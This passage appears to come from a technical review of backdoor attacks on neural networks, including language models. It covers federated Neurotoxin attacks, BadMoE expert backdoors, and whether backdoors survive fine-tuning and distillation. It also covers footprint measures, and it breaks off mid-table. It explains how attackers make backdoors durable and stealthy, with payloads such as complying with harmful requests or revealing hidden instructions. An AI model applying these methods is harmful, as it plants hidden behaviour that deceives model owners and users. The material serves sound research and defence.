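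On the other tasks, backdoor lifespan rose from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100 for the attacks that confuse two ordinary classes. The gain was small on IMDB film reviews and one set of handwritten characters, and insignificant on GPT-2, where the ordinary backdoor already faded slowly. Zhang, Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models, but they compared two very different networks from before 2023, so this is only weak evidence about size.

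(The sentiment tasks need a higher threshold, because a classifier with two labels is right half the time by guessing. The text gives it as 75%, but the published tables use 60%.)

### Why only a small exclusion helps

On the Reddit task, backdoors lasted longer when the attack avoided a small share of the weights that clean training changes most, but avoiding too many shortened their lifespan. Excluding between 1% and 5% of the weights lengthened the lifespan for all three trigger sets, from 44, 78 and 124 rounds to between 120 and 302. Excluding 15% lengthened it for one set and shortened it for the other two. At 45%, the backdoors lasted between 1 and 16 rounds.

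Both halves of this result follow from the concentration of the gradient. A few percent of the weights account for most of the movement in honest training, so excluding them removes most of the threat to the backdoor. Excluding more weights adds little protection, because those weights would hardly have moved anyway, and it leaves the attacker fewer weights with which to implement the trigger. The backdoor then starts with a lower ASR, which has less far to fall before it drops below 50%.

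Zhang, Panda and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's backdoors were less sensitive to weight changes. They measured the Hessian of the backdoor loss. If later training moves every weight by a random amount with variance $\tau^2$, the backdoor loss rises on average by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_b)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H_b)$ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. On CIFAR-10 this sum fell from 2,331 for the ordinary attack to 668 for Neurotoxin, so the same random movement would do less than a third of the harm to the backdoor. The longer lifespan may therefore come partly from a backdoor that tolerates movement better, and not only from weights that move less.

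### Effects on clean accuracy

The paper concludes that Neurotoxin has the same minor effect on clean accuracy as the ordinary attack, and this holds on Reddit. Before the attack, the network predicted the next word correctly 16.65% of the time. After 40 rounds with the first trigger set, it scored 16.50% with the ordinary backdoor and 16.42% with Neurotoxin's. After 100 rounds, Neurotoxin's score was 0.17 to 0.20 percentage points lower than the ordinary backdoor's, depending on the trigger set.

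The image results are less consistent. In the CIFAR-10 test in which the attack makes the model confuse two classes, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.2% under the ordinary attack and to 62.3% under Neurotoxin. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was higher under Neurotoxin (49.9%) than under the ordinary attack (47.5%). Part of the CIFAR-10 loss is probably inherent in the attack, because its "triggered" inputs are ordinary images of one class that the model is meant to misclassify.

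None of these comparisons isolates the attack's damage to clean accuracy, because the models were still learning when the attack began. Accuracy often rose during or after the attack, and on CIFAR-10 it later reached about 77% in both attacked models. A fair test would train a third model for the same number of rounds with no attacker. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such a control for its own later attack and found that average accuracy usually changed by less than half a point. Neither study reports instance-wise consistency, which is how often an attacked model agrees with a clean one on individual inputs.

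### Defenses and later tests

Neurotoxin outlasted the ordinary attack under norm clipping, which the server applied in every experiment. It was less resistant to a weak form of differential privacy, in which the server adds a little random noise to every weight. The noise cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 17 rounds to 13 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. Honest updates already disturb the weights that an ordinary backdoor uses, so a little extra noise affects that backdoor less. The noise also disturbs the weights that honest updates rarely change, which removes some of Neurotoxin's advantage.

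In another defense, sparsification, the server applies only the largest entries of the combined update and discards the smaller ones, which Neurotoxin tends to use. This weakened the backdoor on Reddit data but did not eliminate it, possibly because the server ranks the entries after adding the attacker's contribution, which can make some of the attacked entries large enough to keep. A detector that looked for unusual individual updates did not stop the attack in a test on handwritten digits.

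*DOPA* includes a more recent test of Neurotoxin, with much worse results for the attacker. Qin and colleagues simulated 100 participants training on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round, and allowed 50 rounds for the attack. With one compromised participant, the average ASR over the next ten rounds was 0.76%. With ten compromised, it was 63.5% under plain averaging, but below 3.4% under 11 of the 13 other ways of combining updates they tested.

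This result conflicts with the 2022 study less than it seems to. A single participant would be selected about five times in 50 rounds on average, whereas the attacker in the original CIFAR-10 tests took part in 200 or 250 rounds. An ASR below 1% suggests that the backdoor never formed, in which case the test could not measure its durability. Qin and colleagues say they got results similar to the original ones when they lengthened the attack. They were comparing Neurotoxin with their own method, but it seems right that restricting the weights slows the attack and that Neurotoxin therefore needs an attacker who can take part often.

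Later attacks try to make the backdoor last by changing the trigger rather than choosing which weights to update. Qin and colleagues look for a trigger that works across several simulated versions of honest training. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adjusts the trigger to make the backdoor task as distinct as possible from the main task, so that honest updates interfere with it less. In the linear review classifier, this means finding a feature with a smaller $s$, whereas Neurotoxin takes the trigger's features as given and avoids updating certain weights.

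*FedSurrogate*, the defense that inspects selected layers, held three attacks, including Neurotoxin, to a very low ASR. Abacha and colleagues report false alarms on fewer than 10% of honest participants in those tests. But the defense requires the server to see each participant's update. Many deployed systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, and Zhang, Panda and colleagues note that this rules out any defense that inspects updates one by one. Secure aggregation doesn't rule out noise or sparsification.

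### What "rarely used" can mean

To find weights that clean training rarely changes, Neurotoxin looks for small gradients on clean data. Other work looks for weights with small values, neurons that are seldom active, or parts of a model that are seldom selected. A weight can have one of these properties without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

The difference appears in the formula for the gradient of one weight. In a feed-forward matrix $W$ with activations $k$ and output $v = Wk$, the gradient for the weight that connects activation $j$ to output $i$ is

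$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}\,k_j$$

If neuron $j$ is inactive on every clean input, $k_j$ is zero and so is the gradient. The outgoing weights of a rarely active neuron are therefore usually ones that clean training rarely changes. The gradient formula doesn't include the value of $W_{ij}$, so a small weight can have a large gradient.

A model can rely on a weight even when its gradient is small. Suppose half of all film reviews contain the word "film", and training has found the best value for that word's weight. The gradients from positive and negative reviews then cancel, so the average is zero, although changing the weight would affect half of all reviews. If an attacker changed it, the gradients would no longer cancel, and further clean training would move the weight back. The gradient before an attack can therefore understate both the attack's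 side effects on clean behavior and how much the backdoor fades with later training.

The forecast is somewhat better than this suggests. One round's update comes from only a few devices, so the gradients don't cancel exactly, and the remainder tends to be larger for weights that many inputs use. (Elastic weight consolidation avoids the cancellation by squaring each gradient before averaging.) The lifespans show that the forecast is accurate enough to make the backdoor last longer, but not that the chosen weights are unimportant to the clean task.

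### Small weights

The number of weights close to zero is an unreliable measure of how much room a model has for a backdoor, because changing some of those weights can affect many clean inputs. In the review classifier, "botanical" and "film" may both have a weight of zero, "botanical" because reviews rarely contain it and "film" because it doesn't indicate the reviewer's opinion. Changing the weight for "film" would affect many more reviews than changing the weight for "botanical".

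Tanveer counted the small weights in several open language models and compared the counts with the results of trying to implant a backdoor. A row of a weight matrix qualified if at least 80% of its entries were smaller than a threshold, which is 0.01 in the table. Unless noted otherwise, the last column refers to the main attempt on each model.

| Model | Rows with mostly small weights | Did the payload appear? |
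|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.009% | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.03% | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34% | yes |
| StableLM-1.6B | 0.40% | no |
| GPT-2 | 0.48% | yes |
| Phi-2 | 0.85% | yes |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.83% | only with larger weight changes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.02% | no |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.5% | no, but yes with three other triggers |

The counts don't predict which attacks succeeded. Phi-4-mini had the fewest qualifying rows and produced the payload, while the first attempts on the three models with the most rows all failed. Gemma-2's result also changed with the trigger, though its count of small weights stayed the same. The attempts differed in trigger, numerical precision and length, and most were single runs, so the table also can't establish that small weights make a backdoor harder to implant. But it does weaken the case for using such counts to measure risk. Tanveer therefore treats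 weight size as a description of the model, not as evidence that parts of it are inactive.

### Seldom-active neurons

A neuron's activity on clean inputs is a more direct measure of whether the model uses it. Tanveer cites an attack by Zeng and colleagues that builds backdoors from dormant neurons. The single-neuron edit in Llama-3.2 illustrates the advantage, because it changed almost nothing on clean inputs. But the editor made that neuron selective by rewriting it, so the edit is not evidence that the model already had an idle neuron.

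If a backdoor sits in neurons that ordinary text seldom activates, deleting the least active ones should remove it. Tanveer tested this by setting rows with low activation to zero. Deleting 1% of the selected rows removed the payload in Llama-3.2, while Phi-2 required 5%. The backdoor's survival at 1% in Phi-2 is not surprising, because it was in the tables of token vectors at the model's input and output. Tanveer tested only two models at a few settings, and a deletion can also break a backdoor by disturbing the rest of the computation.

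### Seldom-selected experts

Some large language models have a more clear-cut form of inactivity. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. A small network called the router picks a few of them for each token, and the layer adds their outputs together:

$$h(q) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{selected}} \alpha_i(q)\,E_i(q)$$

Here $q$ is the representation of the token, $E_i$ is expert $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share that the router gives it. An expert that the router doesn't select has no effect on that token at that layer. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BadMoE*, use this to bound the effect of changing some of the experts:

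$$\|\Delta h(q)\| \le \Gamma(q)\,m(q)$$

The quantity $m(q)$ is the total share that the router gives to the changed experts, and $\Gamma(q)$ is the largest change in any of their outputs. If the router selects none of the changed experts for a clean token, $m(q)$ is zero and the changes have no direct effect.

The attack picks two experts that the model seldom uses on the target task, finds a trigger that the router tends to send to them, and trains the model to produce the payload when the trigger appears. Training leaves the router unchanged but also adjusts the attention parameters, which are used to process every token. The bound therefore covers only part of the change, and clean outputs can still shift even when the router sends no tokens to either expert.

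How often the altered experts are used also varies by model. On clean instructions, OLMoE's router selected the two altered experts for 1.9% and 0.3% of tokens. Mixtral's router selected its two for 20% and 22%, close to the average of 25% for a model that has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token.

Wang, Pang and colleagues tested the attack on three models, each with six combinations of dataset and payload. The ASR was above 98% in 14 of the 18 cases, and most clean scores were within a point of those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without poison. They repeated some runs with other experts to test how much the choice of experts matters. In this table, the payload is an insult added to the model's answer, and helpfulness is a language model's rating of clean answers from 1 to 10.

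| Experts changed | Mixtral ASR | Mixtral helpfulness | OLMoE ASR | OLMoE helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least used | 97.8% | 5.91 | 99.5% | 5.42 |
| Medium use | 96.2% | 5.89 | 74.7% | 5.42 |
| Most used | 84.5% | 5.90 | 94.7% | 5.48 |
| Random | 80.8% | 5.96 | 95.3% | 5.47 |

Changing seldom-used experts gave the strongest trigger, but clean answers were about equally good whichever experts the attacker changed. The same was true of a news-classification task, where clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 92.8%. These results support changing seldom-used experts to strengthen the trigger, but they give no sign that doing so protects clean behavior, at least as measured by average scores.

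The backdoor depends on the two altered experts. When the researchers restored these experts' clean weights, the payload appeared on none of 200 triggered inputs in any of the three models, whereas restoring the same number of other experts left the ASR at 98% or more. Forcing clean inputs through the altered experts produced no payloads. The backdoor therefore requires the model to select these experts, but ordinary text that reaches them does not necessarily trigger it.

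*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that uses the experts most sensitive to the task rather than idle ones, and reports high attack success with clean performance preserved. Wang, Pang and colleagues found an attack success rate below 16% when they ran the attack with the model's ordinary routing. They explain that the attack is designed to control the routing while the model is in use, which someone who only publishes a model cannot do.

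### When quiet weights start to move

All these measures depend on the data used, and the data can change. *BadMoE* describes a version of OLMoE with the backdoor in two other experts. The router selected these experts for 4.5% and 9.9% of tokens in ordinary instructions, but for 72% and 55% when the task was summarizing conversations, which made them the most used in their layer.

In this test, the backdoored model scored 35.07 on the usual measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 34.89 for the unpoisoned model. Heavy use of altered experts therefore doesn't always cause visible damage. Wang, Pang and colleagues report that a defender could eliminate the backdoor by removing experts that seemed idle on the target task, but that doing so substantially reduced performance on unrelated tasks.

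The backdoor's durability also depends on the data used for further training. An expert receives no gradient from clean tokens that don't select it, so more training on those tokens would change it only through weight decay. If the owner instead trained the model to summarize conversations, those two experts would receive gradients from more than half of the tokens. This might not erase the backdoor, because the new gradients may not oppose the attacker's changes, but the experts' inactivity would no longer protect it.

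Neurotoxin's forecast has the same weakness because it relies on the next rounds resembling the last one. Suppose a film site starts to collect reviews of nature documentaries after an attacker has tied a payload to botanical words. Honest training then changes the trigger's weight more, so the backdoor fades faster. Until it fades, the attacker's change to that weight harms predictions on more clean reviews.

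## Whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning and distillation

Many people who download a model fine-tune it on their own data or use it as the teacher of a smaller model. The attacker has no part in this training and usually can't predict it. A backdoor that barely changes the model's clean behavior could be more likely to survive, because later training has little to correct. But it could also be easier to lose, because it may be isolated from the behavior the new owner wants to keep.

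### Avoiding the clean task's weights or sharing them

Suppose later training moves the weights by $u$. The backdoor loss then changes by about

$$g_b \cdot u + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top H_b\,u$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and $H_b$ is its Hessian. The backdoor weakens when this loss rises. For one small step of clean training, $u = -\eta\,g_m$, where $g_m$ is the gradient of the clean loss, so the first term is $-\eta\,g_b \cdot g_m$.

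One hypothesis, which Neurotoxin relies on, is that a backdoor lasts if it avoids the weights that the clean task uses. The dot product of the clean and backdoor gradients is then close to zero, so clean training mostly leaves the backdoor intact. The opposite hypothesis is that a backdoor lasts if it shares those weights in a way that makes clean training reinforce it. The dot product is then positive, so every clean training step also lowers the backdoor loss.

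In the linear review classifier, the clean task barely relies on a rare botanical word used as a trigger. It does rely on "wonderful", so fine-tuning on ordinary reviews would keep reinforcing that word's association with a positive label. But an attacker who gave "wonderful" enough weight to override a scathing review would also change the labels of many clean reviews. This side effect may be smaller in a deep network because it can respond to combinations of features.

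The hypotheses predict different outcomes when a model forgets the clean task. The backdoor should survive if it uses different weights from the task, but fade if it uses the same ones.

### Continual fine-tuning of language models

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the sharing hypothesis on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The clean task was to label the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the payload was a fixed refusal to answer. A simulated user then fine-tuned each model on clean sentiment examples, and afterwards on math and programming problems. In the main tests, the second round also included some sentiment examples to keep the model from forgetting that task, a technique called replay.

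The study compared a trigger made of rare tokens with an aligned trigger, chosen to make the backdoor's gradient resemble the clean task's. The cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.20 for the rare-token trigger and 0.60 for the aligned one. In the smallest model, sentiment training reduced the rare-token trigger's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 70%, while the aligned trigger's ASR stayed at 100%. Clean accuracy was 91.1% with the rare-token trigger and 92.9% with the aligned one.

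In the two larger models, the rare-token trigger's ASR fell from 46% to 0% and from 87% to 4%, with clean accuracies of 95.1% and 94.0%. This trigger started out weaker than the aligned trigger in these models, so comparing the two isn't quite fair. A third trigger, chosen only to be easy to learn, allows a fairer comparison because it and the aligned trigger both had an ASR of 100% in every model at release.

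| Model | Trigger | ASR after sentiment training | Clean accuracy | ASR after math and code | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | easy to learn | 91% | 90.9% | 15% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | aligned | 100% | 92.9% | 99% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | easy to learn | 4% | 94.7% | 17% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | aligned | 100% | 94.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | easy to learn | 77% | 93.5% | 29% | 93.8% |
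| Llama-3.2-1B | aligned | 100% | 93.4% | 100% | 92.5% |

A backdoor with a strong trigger at release may therefore not survive later training. Clean accuracy after sentiment training can't be used to tell whether it survived, since accuracy is about the same whether the backdoor lasted or nearly disappeared.

The best evidence for sharing comes from leaving out replay. When the user trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on math and code alone, its sentiment accuracy fell to 80.8% and the aligned trigger's ASR fell to 67%. With replay, the figures were 87.8% and 100%. The backdoor faded when the clean task did, as the sharing hypothesis predicts. Replay didn't protect the easy-to-learn trigger, so practicing the clean task preserves some backdoors but not others. (Keeping part of the model frozen also preserved the backdoor, with an ASR of 100% and a sentiment accuracy of 95.0%, but the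 model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems. Either hypothesis predicts that a backdoor will survive in weights that don't move.)

Two other variations made little difference. When the order of the two rounds was reversed, the final ASR was 98% and sentiment accuracy was 93.8%. When math was the attacked task, the ASR was still 100% after both rounds, and math accuracy was 51.5%.

The gradient explanation is less well supported than the durability results. Cui and colleagues report the similarity for only two triggers, and a similarity of 0.20 is still positive. If the weight gradients were related in the same way, clean training should have slightly strengthened the rare-token trigger, but it weakened the trigger instead. The published similarities compare gradients at the model's final layer of token representations, which may not reflect what happens to the weights. Cui and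 colleagues also argue that clean fine-tuning can't raise the backdoor loss when the gradients are perfectly aligned, but this holds only for small updates because their formula includes a term that grows with the square of the weight change.

One model with the aligned trigger was also less accurate on clean inputs. After both rounds of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% on sentiment and 41.0% on math, while a model without a backdoor scored 93.6% and 58.9%. The backdoor may not be the cause, because the other two models showed no comparable loss and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.2% on math when the rounds were reversed. Still, the result doesn't support the paper's general claim that clean performance is preserved.

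BadEdit's edits are designed to spare clean activations, and its ASR hardly changed in the two larger models. It went from 53% to 52% in one and from 49% to 55% in the other, with final clean accuracies of 94.0% and 89.5%. This may be only weak support for the avoidance hypothesis, because these rates may not indicate a working backdoor. BadEdit's original payload is a fixed label, and a clean model already gives either sentiment label to about half of a balanced set of reviews. If the test included reviews that already had the target label, a clean model could also have an ASR near 50%.

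### Repairing the anchored model

In their 2021 anchoring study, Zhang and colleagues compared the durability of backdoors that altered clean behavior by different amounts. They used 2,000 images to repair three backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers: one that had learned the backdoor from random starting weights, one through ordinary fine-tuning of a clean model, and one through fine-tuning with the anchoring penalty.

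| How the backdoor was implanted | Clean accuracy before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Neural attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 94.7% | removed it | removed it |
| Fine-tuning a clean model | 93.6–94.8% | partly removed it | removed nearly all of it |
| Fine-tuning with anchoring | 94.4–94.9% | failed | removed nearly all of it |

(The accuracy ranges cover attackers with 640 images and with the full training set. Zhang and colleagues' discussion of the repairs doesn't mention clean accuracy afterwards.)

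The backdoor that affected clean behavior least was the hardest to remove by ordinary fine-tuning, probably because an anchored model already gives nearly the same outputs on clean images as the clean model. The repair images therefore produce small gradients and hardly change the weights. But this doesn't explain why the backdoor trained from scratch disappeared, since that model was also accurate on clean images. Its weights were far from the clean model's, which may have made the backdoor easier to disrupt.

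Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the suspect model while pulling its internal activity toward that of a teacher, which in this test was another clean model. It can therefore change the weights even when every clean answer is already right. Anchoring the logits constrains internal activity little, which may be why it gave the backdoor so little protection against NAD. Keeping clean outputs nearly unchanged can protect a backdoor from training on correct answers without protecting it from training that also compares internal activity.

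### The effect of the learning rate

These 2021 results come from one kind of image classifier. More recent tests on language models show that survival also depends on how hard the new owner trains. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) studied models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. The payload was a wrong answer to a logic question. The table gives the ASR after 25 passes of clean fine-tuning on 9,000 examples, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

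| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 99% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 99% (100%) |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99% (100%) |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 33% (99%) | 69% (100%) | 0% (100%) |

Fine-tuning left the backdoor practically untouched at the two lower learning rates but eroded it at the highest. The Hessian term predicts a sharp change like this. If the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate, raising the rate from $3\times10^{-5}$ to $1\times10^{-4}$ moves them 3.3 times as far and makes the second-order rise in the backdoor loss about 11 times as large.

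The role of weight decay is less clear. Parekh reports that only the highest learning rate combined with strong decay removed the backdoor completely, but more of it survived with mild decay than with none. If each training step used 32 examples, the strongest setting would shrink an unused weight by only about 7% over the run, so the clean gradients probably caused most of the backdoor's weakening. The differences within the bottom row may partly reflect chance variation between runs.

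The optimizer also matters for the avoidance hypothesis. Engineers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. A weight with small gradients can then move about as far per step as one with large gradients, so a backdoor in weights with small clean gradients is less protected than it would be under plain gradient descent, unless those gradients are exactly zero.

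Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so the owner could not have used it to tell whether the repair had worked. These results also suggest that the owner could have used the highest learning rate without harming the model. But the task was easy for the model, and a high learning rate might damage abilities that this test didn't measure.

### Fine-tuning on an unrelated task

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even when the new task is unrelated to it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger, so triggered text looks ordinary. They used a programming dataset to implant a backdoor that makes the model reveal its hidden instructions. Before further training, the model revealed them on 75% to 100% of inputs at or slightly above the length threshold. After fine-tuning on news classification, the attack success rate was about 40%. The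 model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task.

An owner who tested the model only on the new task would thus have no reason to suspect it, although the backdoor had lost more than half its strength. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two hypotheses. The network uses position information on every input, which suggests sharing, but the news task doesn't reward the model for revealing its instructions.

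A length trigger also has a weakness that a rare phrase doesn't, because ordinary training data contain long texts with normal answers, and each one directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Wen and colleagues measured this by adding such examples to the data that implanted a related backdoor. With 100 of them, the ASR was 94.9% for a trigger that covered all lengths above a threshold, but only 78.1% for one that required an exact length. Clean accuracy was 91.6% and 91.4%, respectively. Similar examples could contribute to the erosion during later fine-tuning.

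### Why distillation usually drops the backdoor

Attackers can use distillation as a penalty to preserve clean behavior, but a new owner can use it to train another model (the student) from the downloaded one (the teacher). The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on texts the owner chooses, usually by minimizing the KL divergence.

Suppose the backdoored teacher gives exactly the same probabilities as the clean model on all the clean texts used for distillation. The student's loss is then the same with either teacher, whatever the student's weights. If the student starts from the same weights and sees the texts in the same order, it ends up as the same model with either teacher. The backdoor therefore can't transfer through clean data, however strong it is in the teacher.

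In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six existing backdoored versions of Llama 2 into clean student models using Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions. The backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93%, but no student's exceeded 5.7%. Without the trigger, the students complied with 1.3% to 4.3% of the requests. Five of the students scored 0.45 or 0.46 on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 0.46 for the clean model.

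De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the triggers' rarity. The trigger words occurred in about 1% of the instructions or not at all, so the student almost never saw how the teacher responded to them. The sixth teacher had the highest ASR, 93.3%, and an MMLU score of only 0.38. Its student had the same MMLU score but an ASR of 2.0%, so it apparently inherited the teacher's weaker general performance without the backdoor.

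### Triggers made of common words

But distillation does not reliably remove a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues also built teachers whose trigger combined several words that are each common in the expected distillation data but seldom occur together. The teacher's answers therefore look normal, but a single trigger word can slightly raise the probability of the payload, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

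The attacker chose the words to suit Alpaca. The owner then distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student on one of four datasets. The next table gives the share of answers that showed the payload, with the student's ASR in the last column.

| Payload | Distillation data | Clean teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, no trigger | Backdoored teacher, trigger |
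|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | Alpaca | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| Answering harmful requests | Conversations | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Answering harmful requests | Code | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Answering harmful requests | Math | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Answering in French | Alpaca | 0.0% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Answering in French | Conversations | 0.0% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Answering in French | Code | 0.0% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
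| Answering in French | Math | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

The French results are clear evidence of transfer because a clean student never answers in French on these tests. The Alpaca students scored about 0.60 on MMLU with either payload.

For harmful requests, the evidence that backdoors survive distillation is weaker than the attack success rate (ASR) suggests. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (ICLR 2026) reports that backdoors often transfer even if the attacker has only partial information about the distillation data. But on conversations and code, the trigger only raised the student's compliance with harmful requests to about that of a student with a clean teacher. The attacker had trained the teacher to refuse more harmful requests without the trigger, and the students inherited this too. Transfer was stronger when the attacker planned for several datasets. One student reached an ASR of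 59.9% on conversations and complied with 6.4% of harmful requests without the trigger.

Results also varied between model families. A Qwen student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45.3% without it, so its owner would quickly notice a problem. A Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher answered about 21% in both cases, so the trigger had no effect. With the French payload, students from the same model pairs had ASRs of 49.7% and 68.6% and false trigger rates below 4%.

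To test whether the common words carry the backdoor, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example containing any of them, then gradually put the examples back. Transfer grew as the share of these examples increased. Examples with just one of the words accounted for most of the effect, probably because they were by far the most numerous.

This mechanism limits how stealthy such a teacher can be, because its outputs must differ from the clean model's on ordinary texts that contain single trigger words. Otherwise the student would have no backdoor signal to learn from. The differences may be too small to change any answer, but an auditor with the clean model could look for them by comparing the KL divergence between the two models on texts with and without particular words. De Muri and colleagues measure stealth by answers and benchmark scores, so the size of these differences is unknown.

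The backdoored teachers did lose some benchmark performance. Those with the harmful payload scored 0.45 to 0.47 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with 0.55 for the clean model. Their MMLU scores fell by only 0.02 or 0.03. With the French payload, MMLU fell by about as much, but TruthfulQA stayed level or rose slightly. The TruthfulQA drop may therefore come from the harmful payload or the added refusals, not from using common words.

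The learning rate has the opposite effect here from its effect in clean fine-tuning, because the teacher's probabilities contain the backdoor. With the French payload, De Muri and colleagues found:

| Student's learning rate | ASR | False trigger rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 28.1% | 4.0% | 0.61 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 64.0% | 1.9% | 0.61 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 76.2% | 2.5% | 0.54 |
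| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 76.9% | 2.8% | 0.40 |

At the highest rate, the student performs so poorly on MMLU that its owner would probably discard it. But between the two lowest rates, the ASR more than doubles while the MMLU score stays the same.

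## Traces left in weights and internal representations

A backdoored model can match the clean model on every clean input, but it must differ from it internally, because two networks with the same design and weights give the same outputs on all inputs, including triggered ones. In the linear review classifier, the backdoor changes the weight on botanical vocabulary from 0 to 2. Comparing the two models' weights reveals this change, but testing on clean reviews can't reveal it if no clean review contains a botanical word.

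Networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight matrices but not the function the network computes. Separately trained networks differ in neuron order as well as in what they have learned. An auditor who finds a difference in the weights therefore has to know what ordinary differences look like before treating it as evidence of a backdoor.

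### Inputs, features and parameters

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the traces of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. It defines a footprint as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behavior, and looks for footprints in three spaces. It distinguishes footprints from latent stealthiness, which is how hard it is to tell a backdoored model from a clean one under every relevant inspection. No finite set of tests can measure latent stealthiness, so a small footprint only means that one kind of inspection found little.

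An input-space footprint is the change that the trigger makes to the input, and different measures of it can rank the same attacks differently. On CIFAR-100, the patch used in the *BadNets* attack changes the pixels by a total of 13.3, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1, and its largest single change is 0.84. BppAttack slightly reduces color precision across the whole image. Its total change is larger, at 24.3, but no pixel value changes by more than about 0.02.

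A feature-space footprint is a separation between clean and triggered inputs inside the model. Tajalli and colleagues take the list of values in the network's next-to-last layer for each image and check whether the triggered images form a group of their own. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each image, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

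$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If triggered reviews lay at a distance of 1 from one another and 4 from the clean reviews, each would score 0.75. A score near zero means that the groups overlap. On CIFAR-10, the patch attack scored 0.51 in its stronger version. Adap-Patch, an attack designed to mix the groups, scored 0.25 and 0.05 in its two versions. (Tajalli and colleagues compute the score on a two-dimensional map of the features that doesn't preserve distances, so it's better for comparing attacks than for judging a single model.)

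A backdoor leaves a parameter-space footprint when it is concentrated in particular neurons, channels or weights. Evaluators use parameter measures to look for the parts of the network that carry out the backdoor. Feature measures depend on which inputs the evaluator chooses, and two models can represent a sample of images similarly while relying on different internal parts.

### Trigger response and influence

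The two main parameter measures apply to the channels of a convolutional network. Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly a channel responds to the trigger:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_j = \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl\|a_j(T(x)) - a_j(x)\bigr\|$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the output of channel $j$ for image $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger. The published value for a model is the largest in its last convolutional layer.

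The second measure, UCLC, is an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the channel can amplify a change in its input. Tajalli and colleagues use UCLC to estimate the channel's influence on later layers, because a channel that amplifies strongly can send them large signals. The estimate is indirect, since the influence also depends on how those layers use the signals. The published figure is the largest value in any layer.

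The linear review classifier shows why an evaluator needs to measure both a feature's response to the trigger and its influence on the output. The trigger raises the botanical feature from 0 to 3 (its response), and the feature's weight is 2 (its influence), so the logit shifts by 6. The feature for the word "wonderful" may also have a large weight, but it doesn't respond to the trigger. A word-count feature responds slightly, but this has no effect if its weight is zero.

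Tajalli and colleagues therefore also multiply the two. Their combined measure first divides each channel's response by the response of the same channel in a clean model:

$$\mathrm{TUP}_j = \frac{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{backdoored}}}{\mathrm{TAC}_j^{\text{clean}}}\cdot \mathrm{UCLC}_j$$

The division corrects for the size of the trigger, since a trigger that changes much of the image will also disturb a clean model. But the ratio compares channels with the same index, which may not serve the same function in two separately trained networks. It is therefore easiest to interpret when the attacker created the backdoored model by editing the clean one.

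Computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't have. Of the measures in the study, only UCLC can be computed from the model's weights alone.

### The one-channel attack

DFBA, an attack that takes over one channel in each layer, is the study's clearest example of a hidden change. The table compares it with a clean ResNet-18 and four other attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | UCLC | TAC |
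|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 94.7% | 6.09 | – |
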